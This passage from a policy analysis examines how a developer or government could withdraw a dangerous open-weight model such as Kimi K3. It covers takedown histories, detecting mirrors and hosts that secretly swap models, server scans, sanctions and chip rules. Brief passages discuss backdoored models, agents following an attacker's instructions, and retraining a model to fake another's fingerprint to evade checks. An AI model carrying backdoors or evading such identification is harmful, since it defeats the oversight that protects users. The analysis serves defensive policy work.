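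The case is different when a model helps its users attack other people. The dangerous operators are then the attackers, who don't want to fix anything and can learn from a public warning which model to get. Honest operators may stop using the model, but the attackers can keep using it.

Even where operators are the victims, a warning can do harm if too few of them respond. Suppose 20 attackers know about a backdoor in a model that 1,000 companies run. Each attacker could target any company, so there are 20,000 possible attacks. A public warning tells 200 more attackers, and 70% of the companies stop using the model. That leaves 220 attackers and 300 companies, or 66,000 possible attacks. The warning reduces the number of possible attacks only if more than about 91% of the companies stop using the model. Roughly that share of operators had responded two months after Heartbleed, but the response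 rate for an ordinary car recall is far lower.

This calculation overstates the case for secrecy if the attackers would have found out anyway. If all 220 attackers would have learned of the backdoor within a week, the warning would cut the possible attacks from 220,000 to 66,000. So developers should publish sooner when a flaw is easy to rediscover or when attacks have started, and the PHP case suggests that AI tools are making rediscovery much easier.

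News of a withdrawal can also lead people to save copies. The PHP secret began spreading about 23 hours before the release. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of files take about three and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit connection, so a similar leak would give people enough time to get the model. They might want it for research, out of defiance, or because they expected it to become scarce, whereas PHP users have no comparable reason to collect vulnerable versions.

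The large hosts already have the files, so warning them privately creates few new copies. A developer could warn them first and take down its download page before anybody else heard. It would then have to decide whether to explain the danger publicly. If the danger is a backdoor, the developer should explain it, because the people at risk need to know. If the model is unexpectedly good at helping with weapons, the developer could tell operators to stop running it without describing what it can do, although curious people would start looking.

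If nobody else seems to have noticed the danger, it might be better for a developer not to mention it publicly for a while. The developer could release a better and safer model, let most operators switch to it on their own, and privately warn those who can defend against the misuse, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. This would remove few copies from people determined to keep them, but it would avoid telling them which model was worth keeping.

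## Removing published weights and detecting copies still in use

After warning the large hosts, a developer can start removing the copies that anyone can download. It can delete its own page without help, but it has to ask platforms to take down mirrors and modified versions, ask commercial hosts to stop serving the model, and then rely on others to help find copies that are still running.

### What happened to earlier models

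Companies have tried to withdraw published or leaked weights several times since 2023, and copies survived each time.

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download files from one another without a central server. Meta sent takedown requests to sites such as GitHub, but no company controlled the torrent. Within weeks, programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops. That July, Meta let anyone download the next generation, Llama 2, which left it little reason to keep trying to remove the old files.

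In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, saying they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the model re-uploaded it, and commercial hosts kept selling access to the larger version through OpenRouter.

Runway, an AI video company, deleted its pages for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024 without giving a public reason. Programs that fetched the model by name stopped working, but volunteers put up a replacement page on Hugging Face, so developers only had to change the address. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites 2025 research that still lists early versions of Stable Diffusion among the models people commonly use for deepfakes.

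None of the three companies seems to have pursued the copies for long, so these cases mostly show what happens after a brief effort. A government campaign against a model that everybody agreed was dangerous might do better.

Meta had the strongest legal position, because its licence didn't allow researchers to pass the weights on. The licences for WizardLM-2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Kimi K3 let people share copies. If Moonshot asked Hugging Face to remove K3's mirrors, it could hardly argue that the people who posted them had infringed its rights, so Hugging Face would have to rely on its own terms of service. Bengio and colleagues note that platforms can write terms that let them remove models modified for harmful purposes. A platform could extend such terms to any model whose developer has withdrawn it for safety reasons, but it would then need some protection against developers who just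 want to retire a free product.

### Mirrors and the accounts that publish them

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted models on Hugging Face that people had altered to refuse fewer requests. It found 3,471 original repositories (pages that hold a model's files) and 8,164 repositories with compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Nearly all the compressed copies came from people other than the original's producer, since only 24% of producers also republished models.

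If Hugging Face deleted all 3,471 originals, the 8,164 compressed copies would still be online, and they are the versions most people can run. The average number of copies per original also understates the problem for popular models, which an authority is more likely to want to withdraw than obscure ones. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each.

The same figures also offer some hope, because it is much easier to persuade or ban a few accounts than a thousand. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, and two of them, which say they belong to the same team, published about 40%. By contrast, at least 1,055 accounts had published originals, and 61% of those accounts had published only one.

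But banning them would leave almost 4,000 compressed copies and all the originals, and anyone can make a new compressed copy from an original with free software. A platform would have to remove the originals and the copies together, then watch for new uploads.

One of the three accounts, Triangle104, is no longer on Hugging Face, and neither are its 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs reports that copies remain elsewhere but doesn't count them, so this is weak evidence about what a ban achieves.

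The study has other limits. An AI model sorted the repositories in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. The study also covered only Hugging Face, although people get models from other sites. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, has its own model library. Among 1,643 applications that used these altered models, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. ModelScope, a Chinese platform owned by Alibaba, might ignore an American request to remove a model.

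Mainstream models also attract people who make copies. AtomicBot-ai, which makes AI software, compressed K3 even though it expected most people couldn't run the result. Its *Kimi K3 GGUF* describes the files partly as an "archival base" for when hardware or software catches up. Named companies like this would probably take their copies down if Moonshot explained a serious danger, but anyone who had already downloaded the files to archive them would still have them.

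Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after release, its developer has to rely on "ecosystem-level responses", mainly through platforms and downstream operators. Z.AI, which co-developed the framework, publishes open-weight models itself, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. They also warn that a model's restrictions on use often get lost when people upload modified versions.

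### How a platform can recognise a copy

The simplest method is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. Hugging Face computes a hash for each large file it stores, so it could find every exact copy of K3's files on its site with one database search, even if uploaders had renamed them.

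However, changing a single weight produces a different hash. A search for the hashes of 10a Labs' 3,471 originals would therefore find none of the 8,164 compressed copies. The platform could add the hashes of known compressed versions, but the next person to compress the model would produce new ones.

Searching by name finds careless uploaders, but someone who expected a takedown would choose a less obvious name. Hugging Face has hosted a page under a personal account that reproduced Moonshot's description of K3, including its name, and had 20 downloads in a month. It is unclear whether that account ever held all 1.56 terabytes of weights.

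A model's structure is harder to disguise. K3 has 93 layers and 896 "experts", which are parts of the network that it switches between. A model's files normally list these dimensions so that software can load the model. Few other models are likely to have the same combination, so searching for it would probably find most compressed and retrained versions of K3. This would work less well for a small model whose structure many others share.

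For doubtful cases, researchers have developed statistical tests that compare two sets of weights and estimate whether one model descends from the other. Casper and colleagues point out that tracing the ancestry of everything on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A withdrawal needs far fewer, because the platform has to compare each upload with only one model. Merged models, which average the weights of several parents, are still hard to identify with current tests, as are new models trained on the old one's answers. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would normally cover both kinds, so an order could apply to models that the tests fail to identify.

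A developer could also put a watermark in the weights, a hidden pattern that it can look for later. Some watermarks only affect how software picks words from the model's output, and anybody running the model can switch those off. Others are part of the weights, but people routinely compress, retrain or merge models, and these changes can make existing watermarks undetectable. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 and found no mention of watermarks or similar tools. Some developers may use them without saying so, but most existing models probably have no watermark.

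### Checking that a host has really stopped

Commercial hosts are easier to find than mirrors because they advertise. A host that has agreed to stop serving the old model may offer customers a corrected version instead. But it could secretly keep sending some requests to the old model, perhaps because it is cheaper to run, and customers would see only text labeled with the new model's name.

Researchers have built tests for a very similar problem, in which a host charges for one model and answers some requests with a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, sends a host ordinary prompts and feeds the replies into its own copy of the model the host claims to be using. That copy gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, in the reply. The less probable the word, the higher its "surprisal". Each reply then gets a score:

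z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

The expected surprisal is the average for text that the claimed model wrote. A different model tends to choose words that the claimed model would rarely choose, so its replies score higher. Honest hosts also differ in their settings, such as how much randomness they allow, and this shifts all the scores together. The test corrects for the shift, counts the replies that still score above 3, and compares the count with a threshold from trial runs under 16 to 19 legitimate sets of settings.

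TokenRhythm tested this on 26 honest services, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. It then simulated dishonest hosts. The table shows how often 200 ordinary requests were enough to catch a host that claimed to serve Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B but sent some requests to another model.

| Hidden model | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release, run by an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
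| Previous release, run by its own developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Another company's model | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The rows for the previous release matter most for a withdrawal, because a corrected model will usually be closely related to the withdrawn one. Both rows involve the same older model, so the gap between them presumably comes from how the two services configured it. A cheating host with the right settings could therefore escape this test almost every time. A host that sent all its requests to the old model should be easier to catch, but TokenRhythm didn't report tests in which more than 25% of requests went to that model.

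The tests would also flag some honest hosts by mistake. Suppose 200 hosts say they have switched to the corrected model, but ten of them still send a quarter of their requests to the old one. With a 98% detection rate and the highest false-alarm rate, 6.9%, one round of tests would flag about ten cheating hosts and 13 honest ones. Retesting the flagged hosts with new prompts would clear all but about one of the honest hosts and still catch nine or ten of the cheating ones. Two rounds would be affordable for these fairly small models, since each test cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one accelerator chip. Testing a model of K3's size would cost much more, because the tester would have to run the model too.

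A host might instead keep selling the withdrawn model under a made-up name. The tester then has no model named by the host to compare it with, and has to work out which of many known models is producing the answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) do this in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* by asking for random digits and strings. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their choices are skewed in different ways, so a program can learn to recognise each model from its answers.

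In tests on a family of closely related models, the method was given evidence from the right model and from a wrong one, and it told them apart 99% of the time. When a host sent 30% of its requests to another model, the method caught it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. That result covers only pairs of models that were different enough for the test to be able to distinguish them.

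The method has three weaknesses for a withdrawal. First, it can identify only models that the tester has already sampled, so somebody would have to collect the withdrawn model's answers while it was still available. Second, it is sensitive to small technical changes. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that were serving the same model, because they had compressed it differently or ran different software. A hold-out's compressed copy might therefore not match the original's fingerprint closely enough to be identified. Third, a request for random digits is unusual, so a host could recognise it and pass it to a permitted model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like normal traffic for this reason, but in TokenRhythm's own comparison an adapted version of that test caught none of the hosts that swapped models for 10% of requests.

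A determined hold-out could also disguise its copy, since work cited by Zhang and colleagues shows that someone can retrain one model to imitate another's fingerprint. The model names that unofficial resellers advertise are also unreliable. In a survey of these resellers that Zhang and colleagues cite, about 46% of the services failed a fingerprint check, including one that sold what seemed to be a small Chinese model as GPT-5.

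According to AI Beat, Moonshot released a tool for checking hosts, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its earlier model K2.6 after finding that many customer complaints came from hosts that had set the model up wrongly. The verifier runs six sets of tests, covering skills such as reading images, calling other software and writing long answers. It would help Moonshot in a withdrawal mainly because hosts that seek certification are in touch with the company. It wasn't designed to catch deceptive hosts, and a good score shows that a model is capable but doesn't identify it.

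### Who has the hardware to be a hold-out

Private operators don't advertise that they run the model, but they need hardware to run it on. K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights take up at least 12 accelerator chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, not counting working memory. A standard server has eight such chips, so K3 needs more than one server.

Compressed versions need much less memory. The software company Unsloth has published several, and the table lists their sizes and memory requirements, from Unsloth's *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally*. The last column shows how often the compressed model's first choice for the next piece of text matches the full model's.

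| Version of K3 | File size | Memory needed | 141 GB chips needed | Agreement with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,560 GB | 1,600 GB | 12 | 100% |
| Larger 2-bit version | 861 GB | 880 GB | 7 | 90% |
| Smaller 2-bit version | 711 GB | 726 GB | 6 | 84% |
| Smallest 1-bit version | 594 GB | 610 GB | 5 | 79% |

All three compressed versions fit on one eight-chip server, and Unsloth says the smallest can run on a high-end desktop machine, such as a Mac Studio linked to a second computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. With less memory than the table lists, the model still works but runs much more slowly, because it keeps fetching weights from the disk. So one person with expensive equipment at home could keep running K3 after it is withdrawn.

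The quality of such a copy is harder to judge. Many of the 21% of cases where the smallest version disagrees with the full model will be harmless, such as choosing "big" over "large", but mistakes in a long technical answer can build on each other. Unsloth calls its version "surprisingly usable", though it has an interest in promoting it. Quality also depends on who compresses the model. Unsloth tested another group's version of about the same size and found its predictions so poor that it was probably useless.

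In a test that Unsloth posted on Hugging Face, the smallest version produced 36 tokens a second on four of NVIDIA's B200 chips. At that speed, a 10,000-token answer takes less than five minutes. This is far too slow to replace a commercial host with thousands of customers, so such hold-outs hardly matter if harm is proportional to capacity. But it is fast enough for one person who wants help with a weapon, if the compressed model can still give it.

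An ordinary laptop can run a small model. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the repositories held models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. If one of those turned out to be dangerous, almost anyone could keep running a copy after it was withdrawn.

### Scanning the internet for private servers

Some people who run their own models accidentally leave them open to the internet. Ollama doesn't require a password, and several common ways of installing it make the server visible to everyone. The server also returns a list of its models in response to a simple request, so a scanner can look for a withdrawn model by name.

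Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for such servers every day for a year, up to February 2026. They found 13,254 on an average day and 152,137 different addresses over the year. Of these addresses, 26% appeared on only one day, and half on five days or fewer.

This turnover explains why published counts differ so much. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reported 12,269 open servers that February, close to Xu and colleagues' daily figures. Researchers at SentinelLABS and Censys mapped exposed servers in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, and SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* gives their total as 175,000, which is probably a count over many months. Anyone who used the larger number as the baseline for a withdrawal would overestimate how many servers were running at once, and could then report a large drop that never happened.

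Some apparent servers are also decoys meant to attract attackers. Censys reported in *Ollama Drama* that more than half of the open servers it counted were on Amazon's network, and it suspected that many weren't real. In Xu and colleagues' scans, Amazon's cloud accounted for less than 2% of the observations.

The scans also show how operators behave when nobody contacts them. Xu and colleagues looked at five security flaws in Ollama and tracked the addresses running versions without the fix. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of those addresses had a fixed version, and another 30% to 65% had disappeared. Some operators may have taken their servers off the public internet because of the flaws, so the true response rate was probably higher than 2.90%, but most of the servers that stayed visible hadn't changed.

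Even so, the share of servers without the fix for one flaw fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old servers vanished and new ones started with newer software. A withdrawn model's share could fall in the same way even if operators were not obeying, so an authority should follow individual addresses as well as totals. It should also expect newcomers. For each flaw, between 882 and 1,796 addresses first appeared after the starting date with a version that still had the flaw. People who follow an old tutorial could likewise start running a withdrawn model without having heard of the withdrawal.

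Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the server sightings. A developer that found its withdrawn model on rented servers could ask these companies to forward a warning to the customers running it.

Scans like these reveal little about models of K3's size. The most common model Xu and colleagues found was only 271 megabytes. Companies that run large models are more likely to use server programs such as vLLM, which these scans didn't cover. The scans also missed servers behind a firewall and any that used a different port (the numbered channel a program listens on). The owner of an open server can also rename the model.

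Private copies are the largest gap in all these methods. A bank that runs K3 on its internal network has no public page for a platform to check and no public address for a tester to question or a scanner to find. A scan that finds 100 open servers with a withdrawn model could mean that 1,000 copies are in use if one in ten is exposed, or 100,000 if one in a thousand is. Nobody knows the real ratio, but it is probably lowest among the operators who matter most, since someone who keeps a dangerous model on purpose will hide it more carefully than someone who forgot to close a port. If the model is small, there may be no way to find that person until they use it to harm someone, though for a model as large as K3 it may be easier to look for the hardware.

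## Reaching operators who refuse: evidence from sanctions enforcement

Some operators that a developer or government finds will refuse to stop, and many will be in countries that ignore foreign shutdown orders. Governments face the same difficulty with sanctions. When the United States wants a company in Dubai to stop supplying Iran, it usually can't order the company to do anything, so it threatens to cut the company off from banks, suppliers and customers that do have to obey American law.

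### How sanctions bind foreign companies

Sanctions usually start with a list. Once the US Treasury adds a company to its list of blocked parties, American banks have to freeze the company's assets and refuse its payments, and other American businesses have to stop dealing with it. The Commerce Department keeps a separate Entity List, and anyone sending American technology to a company on that list needs a licence, even from abroad.

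Secondary sanctions can penalize foreigners who deal with a listed company even when no American is involved. A foreign bank that serves such a company can lose its accounts at American banks, which it needs to make payments in dollars. In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks with this penalty for helping Russia's military suppliers, and banks in China and Turkey soon began delaying or refusing Russian payments.

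The threat works best on companies with other business to protect. Suppose a cloud company earns $1 million a year from a withdrawn model and $100 million from business that depends on American chips or banks. It should stop serving the model if it sees more than a 1% chance of losing the other business. A criminal group with its own chips and no bank account in its own name has much less to lose.

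In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why only a few governments can make such threats. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it and use it as a chokepoint to cut others off. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. American officials used its records to trace terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

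A cloud company could help with a withdrawal because it knows which customers rent enough chips to run a large model and can close their accounts.

### Why coalitions leak

A government that doesn't control every hub needs help from others. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin found that other countries are more likely to join sanctions if the leading country visibly bears costs and works through an international institution. The dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline shows what can happen when it doesn't. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline, a year after it resumed selling grain to the Soviet Union to help American farmers. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and President Reagan gave up within months.

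If the United States asked other countries to stop running Kimi K3, the request would also look self-serving, because American developers would gain customers from the withdrawal. The request would be more persuasive if the United States withdrew American models with the same dangerous ability.

Earlier statistical studies had found that sanctions succeeded less often when more countries cooperated. Daniel Drezner investigated why in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000). The evidence pointed to a problem with enforcement. Countries joined and then backslid, because their companies wanted the trade or because the target offered them something. Coalitions held together better when an international organisation supported them.

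Suppose ten countries ban a model, and each has an independent 5% chance per month of quietly letting a host resume running it. The chance that all ten bans last is 60% for a month but only 0.2% for a year. With four countries, it is 81% for a month and 9% for a year. If those four controlled nearly all the suitable chips, they would do better without the other six.

Countries outside the coalition can also profit from sanctions. Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) distinguishes governments that support a sanctioned country for political reasons from places whose companies trade with it for profit. The second group often includes allies of the sanctioning country. For example, the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner, became a major route for Iran's trade. Allies may expect more tolerance than an enemy would get, and their companies already have good access to American goods.

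Sanctions on Russia show how much restricted trade can shift to other routes. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), Olena Bilousova and colleagues at the Kyiv School of Economics studied Russia's imports of goods that its military industry needs and that Western governments had restricted. These imports fell sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, then recovered as sellers shipped through places such as China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates. In the first ten months of 2023, they were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level.

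That figure measures the value of the goods, so it probably understates the effect on Russia, which also had to pay middlemen. But access to a model is much easier to reroute than a shipment of electronics. If a host in a third country keeps running the model, customers everywhere can reach it over the internet without anything passing through customs.

### Which chokepoints reach which hold-outs

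A hold-out needs hardware, a place to run it, a copy of the weights and, if it sells access, a way to get paid.

| Chokepoint | What it can withhold | Hold-outs it reaches | Hold-outs it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and exporters | New chips and replacements | Hosts that want to grow | Anyone who already has enough chips |
| Data centres | Space, power and cooling | Companies that keep their chips in someone else's building | Companies with their own buildings, and people at home |
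| Clouds | Rented chips | Most small commercial hosts, and companies without their own hardware | Owners of chips |
| Weight repositories | New downloads | People who don't have the files yet | Anyone with a copy |
| Payment firms | Customers' money | Hosts that sell access to the public | Companies that run the model only for themselves |

Cloud providers are the best chokepoint for a large model, because they can act in minutes and few operators own enough chips to run the model themselves. Payment firms are much less useful. For example, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American companies' machines, and one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Airbnb had not paid any Chinese developer, so a ban on such payments would not have affected it.

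None of the chokepoints does much about a small model on a laptop.

The chokepoints also work better against hosts with many customers than against someone who needs the model briefly. In late November, renting one of NVIDIA's B300 chips cost $7.19 an hour, according to an index quoted by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 would cost about $11,000 a day. If sanctions doubled the price, a host with thin profits might give up. But eight B300s have enough memory to hold K3's weights, and renting them costs about $58 an hour. Doubling that would hardly discourage someone who wanted a few hours' help with a weapon. To stop that person, cloud providers would have to recognise what the customer was doing and refuse the rental.

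### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States has begun to use clouds and data centres as a chokepoint against China. Its restrictions on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies had left a large gap, because a company that couldn't buy the chips could rent them in, say, Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to 2009. That year the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, concluded that renting out computing power was not an export.

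On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule to close much of this gap, and it took effect three days later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. Those already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions".

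Exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership. This is meant to stop a Chinese company from renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. In a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the department had already required Chinese buyers of certain licensed chips to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The new rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt there if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten their access to chips. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States and Singapore is a close partner, which fits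 Early's finding that friendly countries often profit from evasion.

The rule would be of limited use in withdrawing a model because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on which model the customer runs. A Chinese company training a harmless weather model could need a licence, while a Brazilian or American company running a dangerous one would not. Chinese companies can also keep using the chips they have in China, including Chinese-made ones.

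The threshold is also high. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across data centres that work as a single system. NVIDIA's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Eleven 64-chip clusters in one data centre could each run K3 for Chinese companies without together reaching it.

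The rule also formally removed the export category for AI model weights, which came from the January 2025 rule that the department had already dropped. A future administration would have to create a new category to control the export of a closed model's weights this way.

The early effects fall mainly on future models. People familiar with the companies told The Business Times that Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, might have to delay its next flagship model until 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. A think tank estimates that overseas rentals will make up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

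Shutting Chinese companies out of data centres may even help other operators who refuse to withdraw a model, because the chips those companies can't rent become available to everyone else. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rule may not have caused the whole fall.

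Data centres now have to find out who owns many of their largest customers. If a government later needed to reach everyone running a large model, it could start with those records.

### The debate over banning Chinese models

The chip rule doesn't stop American companies from running Chinese open-weight models. The Trump administration has several times considered restricting their use. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes plans from 2025 that officials dropped because they feared slowing innovation, and that were revived by the release of K3 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising a New York Times report, says the options also included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers.

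The options would have had very different effects on copies that Americans had already downloaded.

| Option | What it would do | Likely effect on copies already in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence to send the developer American technology | Almost none |
| Treasury sanctions | Forbid Americans to pay or contract with the developer | Small for companies that have no dealings with it |
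| Ban on clouds dealing with the developer | Stop clouds from signing agreements with it | Large only where the clouds need its permission |
| Liability for hosts | Allow hosting only if the host guarantees security and pays for breaches | Many commercial hosts would probably stop |
| Supply-chain rules | Prohibit risky foreign technology | Potentially large, depending on the wording |

The case of Zhipu suggests that putting a developer on the Entity List does not effectively cut off American access, although Axios reported that it would. Zhipu is on the list, yet the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, notes that anyone can download the weights of its newest model. The list restricts what Americans send to Zhipu, and they send it almost nothing when they download a file.

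A ban on dealing with Moonshot would do more, because it would prevent large American clouds from signing the separate agreement that K3's licence requires of them. They would then have to drop K3 or breach the licence. Smaller hosts and companies that use K3 internally could keep running it.

Making hosts liable comes closest to a real withdrawal power, because it targets the operator and can apply to a particular group of models. But no host could honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden backdoor, so requiring that guarantee would in practice stop at least the companies that take guarantees seriously from hosting those models.

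The first argument for restrictions is that the models are hard to remove later. The House committees compare them to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap, and the government later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Chinese telecom firms had still kept footholds in American networks despite federal crackdowns. A phone mast is also much easier to find than a model that someone has retrained, renamed and built into another product.

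Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Chinese models might contain backdoors and that audits offer only limited assurance. There is some evidence that Chinese models are less secure than American ones. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes government tests in which agents using a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents using American models to follow an attacker's instructions. That finding concerns weak defences in one company's models and doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

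The case against restrictions is mainly about cost and competition. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter arguing that open models support research and give businesses more control over their data. Nearly 200 startups warned that restrictions would raise their costs and strengthen the large companies that sell closed models. OpenAI later signed too, though the Times had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

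Anthropic did not sign. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called banning open models protectionist and ineffective. But he doubted that open weights help defenders more than attackers, and he preferred tighter chip controls and safety tests for all powerful models.

Nearly everyone in this argument stood to gain from their own position. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, startups want cheap models, and closed developers lose customers to open ones. So the companies' positions are weak evidence about the danger.

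The two dangers in the debate call for different remedies. An American ban could protect Americans from a backdoor in a model they run, but it would do little to stop criminals from using the model to break into computers, because they could run it abroad. The House committees cite reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to breach South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. Forbidding American companies such as Airbnb to use Chinese models for customer service would not have prevented that attack.

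The administration backed away from a ban after the industry protested and turned to making American open models more competitive. It continued to threaten individual developers over distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that do this secretly on an industrial scale. Such sanctions would punish a developer for how it made its model, which has little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

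Evidence of danger grew after the retreat. In July, American and British government testers had found that K3's hacking abilities were well below those of the leading models. In September, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release.

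By early December, private companies could still run Chinese models, but the government was removing them from its own systems. *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) announced in October that the Department of Homeland Security had banned DeepSeek from all federal civilian agencies' systems. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that would go further. A House bill would stop agencies from buying software built on Chinese models, even from American companies. The Senate's defence bill would ban the models of ten Chinese developers from the Defense Department, including compressed, retrained or merged versions.

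The Senate's definition is a good model for a withdrawal order because it covers copies that a search by name or hash would miss. It is also easier to apply to government suppliers than to the public, because the government can require a contractor to say which models its product uses and can cancel the contract if the contractor lies.

### The Kaspersky prohibition

American policy towards the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky followed a similar path and eventually reached private customers. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's software. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used its power over risky foreign technology in supply chains to ban the company from selling the software to anyone in the United States. The department feared that the Russian government could use it to spy on American computers or sabotage them. Kaspersky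 denied being a threat.

The prohibition took effect in stages. Kaspersky had to stop making new sales on 20 July 2024. From 29 September it could no longer send updates to American customers, and other companies could no longer resell its software or build it into their own products. Customers who kept using the software did not break the law.

This worked well against many independent users because antivirus software needs constant updates to recognise new attacks. An old copy becomes less useful every week, so customers had a good reason to switch without any threat of punishment. In September 2024 Kaspersky also used its connection to customers' computers to replace its software with another company's antivirus program, UltraAV. The change affected about a million Americans, many of whom complained that they hadn't expected it. It was probably the closest the software industry has come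 to a remote recall, and it depended on the banned company's cooperation.

Neither advantage applies to an open-weight model. K3 will answer questions just as well next year without updates, although competitors may have overtaken it. Moonshot also can't delete it from a customer's machine.

The ban on reselling the software and building it into other products would carry over to AI models much better. A similar rule could bar American companies from selling access to a particular model or products that contain it. It would bind the large hosts without requiring the government to find every private copy. Unlike the Entity List, it would apply to people who already had the files. But American sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and a host could argue in court that published weights qualify.

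The prohibition also applied only in the United States. Kaspersky continued to sell its software in much of the world, which was acceptable because the aim was to protect American computers. A withdrawal meant to keep a weapon-making tool from everyone would have failed under the same limit.

### Too slow, and easy to mistake for an attack

A sanctions campaign on the usual timetable would be far too slow to stop an AI model that was breaking into hospitals. American customers had just over three months between the Kaspersky announcement and the end of updates, and data centres have 90 days to comply with the chip rule. By contrast, Anthropic and its cloud providers apparently switched off Claude Fable 5 within five hours.

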